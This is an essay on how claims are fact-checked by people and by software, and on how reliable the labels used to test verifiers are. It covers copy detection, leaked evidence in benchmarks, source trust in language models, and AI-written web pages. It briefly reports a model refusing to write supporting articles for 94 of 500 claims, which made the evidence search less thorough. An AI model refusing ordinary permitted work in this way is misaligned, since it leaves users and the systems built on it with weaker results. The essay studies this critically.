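People can share an error even when each of them reasons well and has their own evidence. Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people announce their opinions one after another. Suppose each person's private evidence points to the truth 80% of the time, and the first two people agree. The odds that they are right are then 16 to 1. A third person whose evidence points the other way should divide those odds by four, which leaves 4 to 1, so they should still side with the first two.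 Everyone after that is in the same position. A thousand opinions then carry no more information than the first two, and in 4% of cases the first two and everyone who follows them are wrong.

Unpublished doubts may also have protected the figure of 48 human chromosomes. Genetics Unzipped's *The case of the missing human chromosomes* describes an earlier team that studied embryonic liver cells and became convinced that Painter's count was wrong. The team told Levan instead of publishing, for reasons that remain unclear. Anyone who counted published sources at the time would have missed the best evidence against the accepted number.

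In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén suggests how experts can avoid this. A doctor giving a second opinion can set the first doctor's diagnosis aside and report what the symptoms and test results suggest, even if the doctor privately gives that diagnosis some weight. Dellsén argues that, other things being equal, agreement among experts who speak in this way is a more reliable guide to the truth than the same agreement among experts who defer to one another. Each expert may be somewhat less accurate as a result. Fact-checkers and models that check the same claim can likewise either follow earlier verdicts or judge the claim afresh.

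### Reports that fit together

Sources often support one another without reporting the same thing. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) gives an example in which one dubious witness says John was at the scene of a robbery, another says he has a gun, and another says he deposited a large sum in the bank soon afterwards. Each report is weak evidence alone, but together they make a strong case. Philosophers call this mutual fit coherence. But a good novel is also coherent, perhaps more so than real life, and is usually false. Olsson therefore asks when more coherence makes a set of reports more likely to be true.

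Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, work with $n$ witnesses, each of whom reports one statement. The witnesses are independent in the sense that each report depends only on whether its own statement is true, whatever the other facts are and whatever the others report. Let $a_i$ be the probability, before anyone speaks, that exactly $i$ of the statements are false. Let $x$ be how likely a witness is to report a false statement relative to a true one, so that $x = 0$ for a perfect witness and $x = 1$ for a worthless one. Once all the witnesses have spoken, the probability that everything they reported is true is

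$$\frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_nx^n}.$$

If three witnesses all report the same claim, and it had even odds of being true beforehand, then either none of the reports is false or all three are, so $a_0 = a_3 = 0.5$. With $x = 1/4$, the formula gives 64/65, the same 98% as before. Fit matters because when statements are nearly always true together or false together, a false story requires every witness to be wrong at once, and $x^n$ is small. If the witnesses are worthless, however, $x = 1$, the denominator adds up to 1, and the probability stays at its starting value, $a_0$. In this model, coherence can strengthen existing evidence but can't create any, a view that Olsson traces to the philosopher C. I. Lewis.

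Bovens and Hartmann prove that no ranking of sets of reports by coherence works in every case, so a checker cannot always rely on such a ranking to decide which set to trust.

| | Both true | One false | Both false | Confidence if $x = 0.1$ | Confidence if $x = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 74% | 35% |
| Pair B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 85% | 29% |

Pair B is more credible when the witnesses are good, but pair A is more credible when they are poor. Coherence is supposed to depend only on how the statements relate to one another, which is the same in both columns. The rule "trust the more coherent pair" therefore fails for one kind of witness, whichever pair a checker calls more coherent.

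One could object that the comparison is unfair because pair A was twice as likely to be true from the start. Bovens and Hartmann accept that the rule holds for pairs with the same starting probability, but show that it fails for sets of three statements even when their starting probabilities match. In their example, two such sets both start at 5%. With good witnesses, the first rises to 61% and the second to 65%, but with poor witnesses, the first rises to 17% and the second only to 15%. They prefer to give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked by coherence.

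Olsson is more pessimistic and concludes that coherence indicates truth at best in a very weak sense. Poston (2021) argues in *Coherence & Confirmation* that such impossibility theorems have less force against ordinary reasoning than philosophers have assumed. Bovens and Hartmann's theorem rules out a universal ranking, but it doesn't show that the robbery witnesses' agreement is worthless. A checker with independent, partly reliable witnesses can still use the formula.

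The claims within a language model's answer are not independent of one another. When GPT-4o described Kalai's dissertation, the university, year and title it gave fitted together well, and the title suited Kalai's field. But all three came from the same answer, so their consistency was not evidence that they were true.

### Programs that estimate which sources to trust

Since the 2000s, computer scientists have written programs that decide between conflicting sources, a task they call truth discovery or data fusion. Judging which sources are reliable requires the right answers, but finding those answers depends on which sources are reliable, so the programs usually estimate each in turn.

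1. The program gives every source the same weight.
2. For each question, it adds up the weight behind each answer and provisionally accepts the answer with the most.
3. It estimates each source's accuracy from how often that source gave an accepted answer.
4. It gives accurate sources more weight and returns to step 2, until the results stop changing.

For yes-or-no questions, the earlier calculation gives each source's weight. A source with accuracy $A$ multiplies the odds that its answer is correct by $A/(1-A)$, which is 9 for a source that is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for one that is right 60% of the time. Five of the 60% sources together multiply the odds by $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$, which is less than 9, so the program can choose the answer of one 90% source over the majority's.

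Even sources of ordinary data need checking. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) examined two domains where its researchers had expected fairly clean data, and found a surprising amount of inconsistency and many poor sources. The best methods of the time helped but left clear room for improvement.

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied the idea to the web at Google. They judged a page by whether its factual statements were correct, whereas search engines had mostly used outside signals such as links to the page, which measure popularity. They took 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from the web and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. Extraction software makes mistakes, and if it misreads the same phrase on a thousand pages, a thousand sources appear to agree on a falsehood. Their model therefore jointly estimates whether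 a page really contains a statement and whether the statement is true. People checked a sample of the results and confirmed that the method worked.

The basic procedure treats every source as independent, so copying between sources remains a problem. In 2009 Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava published two papers on detecting it. Their approach looks for shared mistakes, much as a teacher marking exams suspects two students who make the same strange mistake but not two who both give the right answer.

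Suppose two sources are each wrong 20% of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent, both give the right answer with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. If one copies the other, that probability is 0.8, so a shared right answer favours copying by only 1.25 to 1. Independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 / 10 = 0.004$, compared with 0.2 if one copies. A shared wrong answer therefore favours copying by 50 to 1, and two or three such answers are close to proof of copying.

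When a source appears to be copying, the program gives its answers less weight and estimates the truth again. The new estimate changes which answers count as mistakes, and therefore which sources look like copiers. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), these methods allow for copiers that add some information of their own, and some also compare when sources update their data. Indirect copying, where several sites copy the same site or one site copies another copier, is harder to handle. *Data Fusion* (2015) reports that detecting copiers significantly improved accuracy in a case study.

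Shared mistakes are less useful for detecting copying when the copied source is accurate, because there are few of them to find. This does little harm on most questions, since the copied answers are right. But on the rare question that the source gets wrong, all its copies will look like independent confirmation.

The procedure can fail when most sources share copied errors. Suppose five websites give the opening years of ten museums. Sites A and B did their own research, and each got a different museum wrong. Site C is wrong about four others, and sites D and E copied everything from C. For those four museums, three sites give the wrong year and two give the right one, so the program accepts the wrong year. It then rates C, D and E 100% accurate because they gave the accepted answer every time. It rates A and B 50% accurate because each disagrees with the accepted answers on those four museums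 and on the one it got wrong. In the next round, the program gives C, D and E even more weight.

Copy detection may make this worse. If the program takes C's years as true, then A and B appear to share four mistakes, and it will flag them as possibly copying from each other. A more cautious program would allow that either set of years could be right, since three sites against two is weak evidence. But the fifty answers alone can't show whether three sites copied a bad source and two did good research, or three sites are excellent and two share bad data.

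A little outside information helps show which account is right. If someone checks one of the four disputed museums against its own archive, they will find that C, D and E share a mistake, which makes the right account much more likely for all ten museums. Information about who copies whom would also help, and *A Survey on Truth Discovery* suggests using it as an extra input when it is available. For example, a shared credit to a news agency shows that twenty newspapers ran the same story.

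If all the sources agree, the program cannot tell whether they are wrong. Given the biology textbooks of 1950, it would have accepted that humans have 48 chromosomes, found no shared mistakes and rated every textbook as accurate. If the liver-cell team had published its correct count of 46, the program would have lowered that team's rating.

### Whether any check goes beyond other sources

A defender of fact-checking can reply that everyone relies on agreement among sources to know anything, so if it isn't good enough, nobody has ever checked a fact. Graves found professional fact-checkers testing claims against what reliable sources accept. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that software that looks for contradictions between a claim and accepted statements suits the field because it matches what practitioners already do. Most people's knowledge of the earth's age, or of their own date of birth,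 also rests on reports.

A person who has compared many sources and found that they fit together may have good reason to believe a claim, but the claim can still be false. In 1950, for example, biologists had good reason to believe that humans have 48 chromosomes, but the correct number is 46. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* notes that modern philosophers who think beliefs are justified by fitting together typically deny that fitting together makes them true.

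The reply also treats all sources alike, though some are closer to the facts. Tjio and Levan relied on other people's work, including a technique adapted from Hsu, and on accepted views about what a chromosome looks like. Their photographs still differed from another textbook, because a photograph of well-separated chromosomes would have shown 48 only if there were 48, while a textbook writer who copied the number would have printed 48 regardless. Goldman's condition likewise requires new evidence to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, even given the evidence already in hand.

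Premise 1 of the sceptical argument is that fact-checking a claim means comparing it with the facts. On this account, people can make that comparison without direct access to the facts. They need evidence that would probably have been different if the claim were false, and they need to know that other sources that agree with the claim are doing more than repeating it.

Checkers need further sources to find out whether sources are independent, as a sceptic can point out, but the new question is often easier to answer. For example, Wikipedia's public record of edits shows whether *Bild* printed "Wilhelm" before or after the Wikipedia edit, without any information about Guttenberg's family. An error in that record would have no reason to coincide with the error in the name. To show that agreement is never evidence, the sceptic would need a much stronger claim, such as the view Goldman attributes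 to some sociologists, that scientists' beliefs come entirely from negotiation with one another and never reflect nature. On that view, no scientist would be more likely to accept a hypothesis because it was true, so agreement would be worthless as evidence. Premise 4 claims only that agreeing sources *can* share an error, which is compatible with the 98% that three independent sources provide.

A checker often can't tell whether sources that agree are independent or copied from one another. Web pages seldom cite a source for a date, so a checker that finds ten biographies of Kalai with the same year for the dissertation may have found ten independent accounts or one account and nine copies. If the odds start even and each independent biography multiplies them by four, the odds that the year is correct are about a million to one in the first case and 4 to 1 in the second. When the origins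 are unknown, a copy of the dissertation's title page is stronger evidence than another ten biographies.

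## Searching for evidence

A verifier that needs a title page, or any other document outside a database, has to search for it. The open web covers far more than Wikidata does, so human checkers could confirm most of the GPT-5.1 entities that Wikidata lacked. But a database's editors have already chosen its sources, read them and settled many of the conflicts between them. A verifier that uses the web instead has to do all of this itself for every claim.

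### One claim from query to verdict

Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, built a program that looks for sources for Wikidata statements. Wikidata had 53 statements about Václav Havel, the Czech playwright and president, that needed a source but had none. One was that Havel received the Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize. The program checked this statement in six steps, each involving a choice.

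| Step | What the program did | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Searched Google for the three parts of the statement, leaving out Wikipedia | Pages that call the prize something else |
| Selection | Kept the first five results | Better sources further down |
| Reading | Skipped PDF files | Two annual reports from the Václav Havel foundation |
| Division | Judged each paragraph of at least 100 characters by itself | Short entries, and facts spread over two paragraphs |
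| Verdict | Accepted only direct proof | Indirect evidence |
| Stopping | Left each page at the first paragraph that passed | Anything further down the page that contradicted it |

The program accepted the claim because one paragraph named Havel among the previous winners. If a later paragraph on the same page had denied the award, the program would not have read it. The program also could not refute a claim, because the language model that judged each paragraph had to give the same answer for a contradictory paragraph as for an irrelevant one.

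The program doesn't check who published the page in any of the six steps. It accepted another of Havel's awards, the Concordia Prize, because an astrology site listed it. The list may be right, but an astrology site is unlikely to have researched Havel's prizes. If the site copied the list from Wikidata, the program only compared Wikidata with itself. Excluding Wikipedia doesn't exclude sites that copy from it or from Wikidata.

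### When nobody has published a refutation

In 2020 a claim spread that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had published a statement that vaccine production would spare sharks, because nobody had a reason to. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) use this claim in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* to show why a search often can't refute a new falsehood. PolitiFact's fact-checkers refuted the shark claim by finding out why people believed it. It relied on the false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil harvested from sharks.

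Glockner and colleagues examined how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false claims. Only 20 of the refutations (27%) used evidence that directly contradicted the claim. Another 49 depended on knowing where the claim came from. In 35 of these, the fact-checkers showed that the claim's source or reasoning did not support it, and in the other 14 they showed that the source was not credible, for example because it was satire. In five of the remaining cases they pointed out that no trusted evidence supported the claim, and in one they relied on experts.

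A language model's invention is even harder to refute in this way, because it often has no source to trace. If a model invents an honorary degree, the checker can usually say only that no record of it was found. The lack of a record is much weaker evidence against an honorary degree than against the killing of half a million sharks, which newspapers would have reported.

Once fact-checkers have published a refutation, a search for the claim will probably find it. This helps a reader who wants to know whether the claim is true, but it spoils a test of whether a program can check claims that no one has checked yet. Glockner and colleagues call such evidence leaked. They examined 16,244 false claims in MultiFC, a dataset that pairs real-world claims with Google results, and software found leaked evidence for 69.7% of them. Some of it came from fact-checking sites and some from pages that repeated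 their verdicts, such as a Pinterest page that called a story about the singer Merle Haggard's will "fake news".

They then read the search results for 100 of the claims that the software had passed as clean, and found leaks in the results for 32. Only 15 of the 100 claims had any original evidence against them, while 40 had evidence in their favour. In 35 of those 40 cases, the supporting page was misinformation. The other five claims were false when made but had since come true.

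Leaks also inflated test scores. Glockner and colleagues trained a small language model to predict PolitiFact's rating of a claim from the search results alone, without showing it the claim. It was right for 59% of the claims with detected leaks and 23% of the other claims. No fact-checker has looked at most of what language models write, so the lower figure is the relevant one for that text.

The main remedy has been to limit evidence by date. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that 50 organisations had checked, and annotators supported each verdict with web pages available before the claim. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 53.2% of the 500 development claims without evidence, while a system that gave the same model retrieved pages reached 72.4%. But 61% of those claims are false, so always answering "refuted" would have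 scored higher than GPT-4o did without evidence.

AVeriTeC led to annual contests in which a verdict counts only if the system also finds enough of the evidence that annotators found. The winner scored 63% in the first contest, which Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. In 2025 the winner scored 33%, as Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the organisers had changed how they scored evidence and required each system to run on one graphics processor in about a minute per claim.

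*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 contest, which used claims that combine text and images. The evidence supplied to contestants was limited by date and excluded fact-checking sites. These restrictions don't remove what a model learned in training, and only 22 of the 352 test claims were newer than the training data of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the winning team used. That team scored 54.55% overall, with 73% on the 22 newer claims and 53% on the rest. These scores show no sign that the model relied on verdicts from its training data, but 22 claims are too few to rule it out.

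All the systems were bad at recognising when there was too little evidence to settle a claim. None scored above 10% on such claims in 2025, and the best entry in 2026 scored 14%. The contests barely penalise this weakness, because only about one in twenty test claims had insufficient evidence and over 70% were false. Claims with insufficient evidence are far more common when a language model writes about obscure subjects, so a verifier that did well in these contests could still misjudge many of the model's claims.

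### What the verifier expects to find

The wording of a query strongly affects what a search finds. Akhtar and colleagues report that, for the same 20 claims, searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6, questions written by a language model for 9, questions written by annotators for 16, and the organisers' full set of queries for 19. But someone checking a new claim wouldn't have the published fact-check that the annotators had, or the annotators' answers, which software used to write some of the full set. The contest systems searched a collection of pages that the organisers had gathered with the full set, so their scores probably overstate how well they would do on the open web.

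Some systems use a language model's guesses about the evidence to guide the search. HerO, which came second in the 2024 contest, has a language model write imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim and then retrieves real passages that resemble them. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) tested how much these articles matter by running a smaller version of HerO on 500 claims, with prompts for articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave both sides.

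One claim was that Sean Connery wrote a letter to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The program used each of two invented articles, one supporting the claim and one refuting it, to decide which real documents to look for. The supporting article cited Walter Isaacson's biography of Jobs and dated it 2008, though it came out in 2011. The refuting article called the story a popular myth.

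The supporting and refuting searches differed most. Only 42% of the documents that either search found appeared in both, compared with 56% for the refuting and neutral searches. Bakke and Heggelund conclude that about half the evidence was unique to each prompt, but that is the share of the two searches' combined results that only one of them found. If both searches returned the same number of documents, each missed about 41% of what the other found in the first comparison and 28% in the second.

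The verdicts changed much less. With supporting articles, the share of claims marked refuted fell by four percentage points and the share marked supported rose by four. With the other two prompts, no category's share changed by more than 0.8 points. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the verifier may rely on a few key passages that every search finds, or that the different documents contain much the same information.

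However, these are changes in totals, and changes to individual verdicts could have cancelled each other out. Bakke and Heggelund traced one false claim, which linked an American politician to a company's hospice fraud. The refuting and neutral prompts led to the correct verdict, "refuted". The supporting prompt led to "conflicting evidence", and HerO's usual prompt led to "not enough evidence". They chose this claim because the verdicts differed, so it doesn't show how often that happens. Still, someone who needs a verdict on a single claim can't rely on the stability of the totals.

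The model also refused to write some of the supporting articles, such as one for the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. It refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims, compared with two when asked for refuting articles. A system that depends on such articles will therefore search less thoroughly for evidence for a controversial claim, even if the claim is true.

A neutral prompt barely helped, scoring 52.2% against 51.8% for HerO's usual prompt, a difference of two claims. Bakke and Heggelund propose gathering evidence from several perspectives at once, but did not test this. LLMpedia's verifier avoided the problem by searching only for the subject's name, but this left more claims unsettled.

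### Which sources models trust

When a search returns conflicting pages, the verifier has to decide which to believe. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models with invented facts, so the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. Each model saw two tables about the same fictional person, place or product. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and named different fictional sources. Models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

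Preferring a government agency to a social media user is a sensible starting point, but repetition reversed the models' preference. When Schuster and colleagues showed them an agency's table and two copies of a user's conflicting table, all 13 models switched to the user's version, and the probability they gave to each answer moved by 30 percentage points on average. The shift was 34 points when the second copy came from a different user, but only 6 when both users' names appeared above a single copy.

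A careful reader would do nearly the opposite, giving weight to the second user but not to the second copy. Wittgenstein described someone buying another copy of the morning paper to check that the first was true, and that extra copy would have changed these models' answers.

Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition usually didn't restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned one small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, while the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preference between sources. The experiment used only short tables. It also did not let the models reason step by step, so newer models that reason before answering may do better.

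After false reports that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron, a search returned pages from the BBC and an Iranian news agency that contradicted each other. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 611 claims for which Google's results conflicted in this way. They tried three ways of using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets.

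| How the program used the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Removed pages from poorly rated outlets | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Ranked passages partly by rating | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Showed the model each outlet's rating | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Showing the model the ratings helped a little. Removing poorly rated outlets made almost no difference, and ranking by rating made results worse, because the most reliable outlet often doesn't have the most relevant page. Even the best figures are less impressive than they look, because 486 of the 611 claims were false, so a program that rejected every claim would have been right 79.5% of the time. Deciding by a vote among the passages did about as well, but apparently only because the vote nearly always went against the claim.

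People found these conflicts hard too. Ge and colleagues gave 20 of the claims to four language researchers, who were right about half the time and often answered "unsure". Seeing the ratings improved their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Model-written text as evidence

Language models write a growing share of the pages that a search can find. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026, correcting for errors in detection software. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites (those that other well-connected sites link to) and 27.5% on the least central. It was also lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones.

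This matters most for obscure subjects, which may be covered only on the small sites where model-written text is most common. LLMpedia, for example, contains about a million articles that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory. If search engines list these articles, a verifier checking one of GPT-5-mini's claims could find the same claim in one of them and wrongly count that article as a second source.

AI search tools already cite AI-generated pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. According to detection software, about 16% of the sources the tools cited were AI-generated. That is below the 24% for the web as a whole, but the two studies used different methods and definitions, so the gap doesn't prove that the tools avoid AI-generated pages. The 16% figure also doesn't show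 how many of the cited pages were wrong.

Some publishers write pages to influence AI tools' answers. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention companies that promote AI-generated "best of" lists that rank their own products first. They also cite a finding that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, which would leave the tools with a worse selection of sources than a human reader has.

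Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested what happens as model-written pages accumulate. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten web pages, then had a small model combine and rewrite them into 20 new ones. When the new pages made up two thirds of the collection, they filled about 80% of the top ten results. The accuracy of the final answers stayed at about 68% to 70%.

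Accuracy probably held up because the new pages repeated what the original ones said. But a checker who counted sources would have found up to thirty pages that agreed, based on at most ten independent accounts. If the original pages had shared an error, the new pages would have repeated it. Combined with the effect of repetition that Schuster and colleagues found, this suggests that rewritten pages could make a verifier more confident without giving it more evidence.

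Yu and colleagues also tested pages that a model had written to be misleading. When these pages made up two thirds of the collection, a standard keyword-matching method gave them about 19% of the top ten places, while a language model that ranked the results kept nearly all of them out. Even with the keyword method, the model that wrote the answers hardly ever cited a misleading page, and accuracy fell only from 68% to 66%. The rewritten pages, however, filled 80% of the top results under both ranking methods. The language-model ranker could recognise poor content, but it could not tell from a well-written page that the facts had come from another page.

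A page archived before 2022 is very unlikely to contain model-written text, so a verifier could give such pages more weight when checking an older fact, such as the year of Kalai's dissertation. For events from 2022 onward, the verifier has to find out where each page's information came from.

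## How reliable human labels are

Researchers measure a verifier's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which usually come from human annotators. Where a label is wrong, a correct verdict counts as a mistake. Suppose a test allows only two verdicts and annotators mislabelled 10% of its claims. A verifier that is right about every claim scores 90%. One that is right about 95% of claims, and whose mistakes are independent of the annotators', scores $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 86\%$. A verifier that makes exactly the same mistakes as the annotators scores 100%, although it is right about only 90% of claims.

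Current models make so few errors that wrong labels can decide which one looks better. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), JEV and OpenAI's GPT-6 judged 240 items from HaluEval, a dataset for detecting hallucinations. JEV differed from the reference labels on 30 items and GPT-6 on 32, so JEV seemed slightly better. After people re-examined a selection of the items and replaced 28 labels, JEV had ten errors and GPT-6 had four. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes the same problem in choosing which meaning a word has in a sentence, where the remaining wrong labels determine the ranking once models are nearly perfect.

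### Why people mislabel claims

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a measurement with several sources of error:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

$Y_{ijt}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives claim $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu_j$ is the correct label. The term $\beta_j$ is error caused by the claim itself. For example, the claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression is false, but an annotator may label it unverifiable. The term $\rho_i$ is error caused by an annotator's lasting tendencies. Someone without medical training, for instance, may reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures every time they see it. The term $\sigma_{ijt}$ is error caused by momentary lapses, such as when a tired annotator forgets that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is.

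A majority vote among several annotators removes most careless mistakes, and it removes individual biases if the annotators differ enough. It doesn't help when nearly all of them get a difficult claim wrong, just as professional fact-checkers can agree and still be wrong.

Annotators may also agree because one defers to another. In a pilot reported in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), researchers checked scientific claims, and the second annotator often deferred to the first when their specialisms differed even slightly.

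### Wrong labels and questions with no single answer

A label is wrong if the claim has one correct verdict under the test's rules and the label differs from it. Replacing the label with that verdict fixes the error. Some claims have no single correct verdict, because competent annotators with all the evidence could defend different ones, so a new label would be no more correct than the old one.

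*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) estimates how common each problem is, using 14 datasets of statements labeled by whether a given document supports them. A language model first removed statements too vague to check, about 42% of the examples. Further filtering and sampling left 1,749. Four models then gave verdicts with reasons, and at least one model disagreed with the human label on 40% of the examples. A model then assessed, in three separate prompts, whether the reasons were complete, coherent and sound. People reviewed only the 344 examples that passed all three assessments.

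Two annotators, from a group of five of the paper's authors, read each of the 344 examples. When neither saw anything debatable, they counted the label as wrong if both accepted the model's reasoning, and the model as wrong if both rejected it. They treated the rest as ambiguous. At first the two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, so they rechecked many of the others to correct their own mistakes. They ended up with 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the original 1,749 examples), 68 model errors and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%).

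| Kind of ambiguity | Share | The document | The statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | Describes a fashion photographer called Richardson | Names Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company calls its tweet a joke and says it meant no offence | The company apologised |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | Lists the phonetic symbol ɲ among a language's sounds | The language has the Spanish *ñ* |
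| Numerical | 10.1% | Gives the average American man's weight as 197.9 pounds | The average is around 198 pounds |

In most of these examples, the annotators could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the document supports the statement. They might all know, for instance, that the photographer is Terry Richardson. A clearer rule, such as one that allows common knowledge or rounding to the nearest pound, would settle many such cases. Instructions also changed the models' verdicts. OpenAI's o1 accepted 87% of the contextually ambiguous statements when the prompt told it to accept whatever the document strongly implied, and 60% with a stricter prompt and nine worked examples.

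People can also disagree about whether an example is ambiguous. One article describes a photographer creeping up on a lion and calls the lion "the hunter". The model had to check the statement that the camera's click alerted the lion to the hunter's presence. It took "the hunter" to mean the photographer and accepted the statement. Seo and colleagues count this as a clear model error because the hunter is the lion. But on that reading, the click alerted the lion to its own presence, so a reader could reasonably side with the model.

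Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples, and ranked the verifiers again. The scores below are macro F1, which averages how well a verifier handles each of the two verdicts, with a maximum of 100.

| Verifier | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
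| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to reason | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained to reason | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to verify statements, seemed better than three larger models until the labels changed.

### Checking only the disagreements

In medical research, discrepant resolution means rechecking only the cases where a new test and an imperfect standard disagree. The FDA, the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, advises against using it to estimate a test's accuracy. A systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reports that the method gives biased estimates.

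In the FDA's example, a new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of 220 patients. A definitive test of the other nine agrees with the new test on eight. If researchers correct the older results for those eight, the new test appears to be right about 219 of 220 patients, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agreed, so the new test was right about only 212, or 96.4%. Rechecking only the disagreements can add agreements but never remove any, so even settling them by coin flip would raise the apparent score.

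The same bias affects the corrected labels in *Verifying the Verifiers*. Nobody inspected the other 1,405 examples, so any mistake the annotators and the models shared remains. Seo and colleagues therefore describe their rates of mislabelled and ambiguous examples as minimums. They also warn against applying the combined figure of about 16% to the full datasets, because they filtered and rebalanced the examples first.

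The selection may have affected the ranking too. A label could change only if one of the four selecting models disagreed with it, so the corrections favour verifiers that tend to agree with those models. Seo and colleagues left the four out of the ranking, but other large models probably resemble them more than MiniCheck does. The ambiguous examples also suggest an effect of selection. On these, o1 scored 9.4 against the original labels, far worse than a coin flip would. Its verdicts must have been nearly always the opposite of the labels, as one would expect if similar models had picked out the labels they disagreed with. Seo and colleagues suggest another cause, that the datasets follow different conventions for ambiguous cases, and both may contribute.

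The ranking depends on the labels, but the new order may still be wrong. To find out, someone would have to check a random sample of the examples on which the models and the labels agreed, as the FDA advises for medical tests. It would also help if annotators didn't read a model's argument before deciding. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), annotators corrected two datasets of sentences paired with logical formulas without seeing any output from the models under test.

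### Specialists and planted errors

To measure how accurate human labels are, researchers need some claims that they already know to be true or false. Huang and colleagues created false claims from deep research reports, which are long documents that a language model writes after searching the scientific literature. They changed real sentences from these reports to make them false, then mixed them in with the claims that specialists were going to check.

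Huang and colleagues introduced errors into sentences from reports. One sentence credited a finding about mobile genes to Guo and colleagues and a finding about genes that rarely move to Forsberg and colleagues, and the altered version swapped the two names. Another sentence estimated that about one bacterial cell in 1,000 carries a resistance gene, and the altered version changed this to one in 300. A third listed persistence among the factors in language learners' listening scores, and the altered version made it the primary factor. For each change, Huang and colleagues only had to confirm that they had introduced an error, which is far easier than checking a new claim from scratch and didn't require a complete record of the facts.

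The test set contains 621 claims, 143 of which had known answers. Of these, 120 contained planted errors, and a cited source clearly supported the other 23. The specialists were doctoral students in fields such as control theory and public health. Each wrote research questions on subjects in which they had published, then chose the three of the six resulting reports they felt most confident checking. They knew the work included hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

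Working alone, the specialists gave the right verdict on 87 of the 143 known-answer claims (60.8%). Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, because most of these claims contained planted errors. The specialists didn't know that, and most claims in the reports were sound.

This result mainly measures how often specialists notice subtle errors, although Huang and colleagues call it a 60% ceiling on expert labels. The specialists caught between 64 of the 120 planted errors (53%), if they were right about all 23 sound claims, and 87 (73%), if they were wrong about all 23. Errors are less common among ordinary claims, of which about 27% turned out to be unsupported. Specialists who accepted every sound claim and caught 53% of the errors would label about 87% of ordinary claims correctly, provided natural errors are as hard to spot as planted ones. That is much better than 60.8%,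 but they would still miss nearly half of the errors that a verifier is supposed to find.

### Audit, then score

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to let verifiers challenge the labels, in a procedure called Audit-then-Score:

1. A verifier checks every claim in the test.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and reasons.
3. An auditor, either a specialist or another program, compares these with the reasons recorded for the current label and accepts whichever are stronger.
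4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the test.
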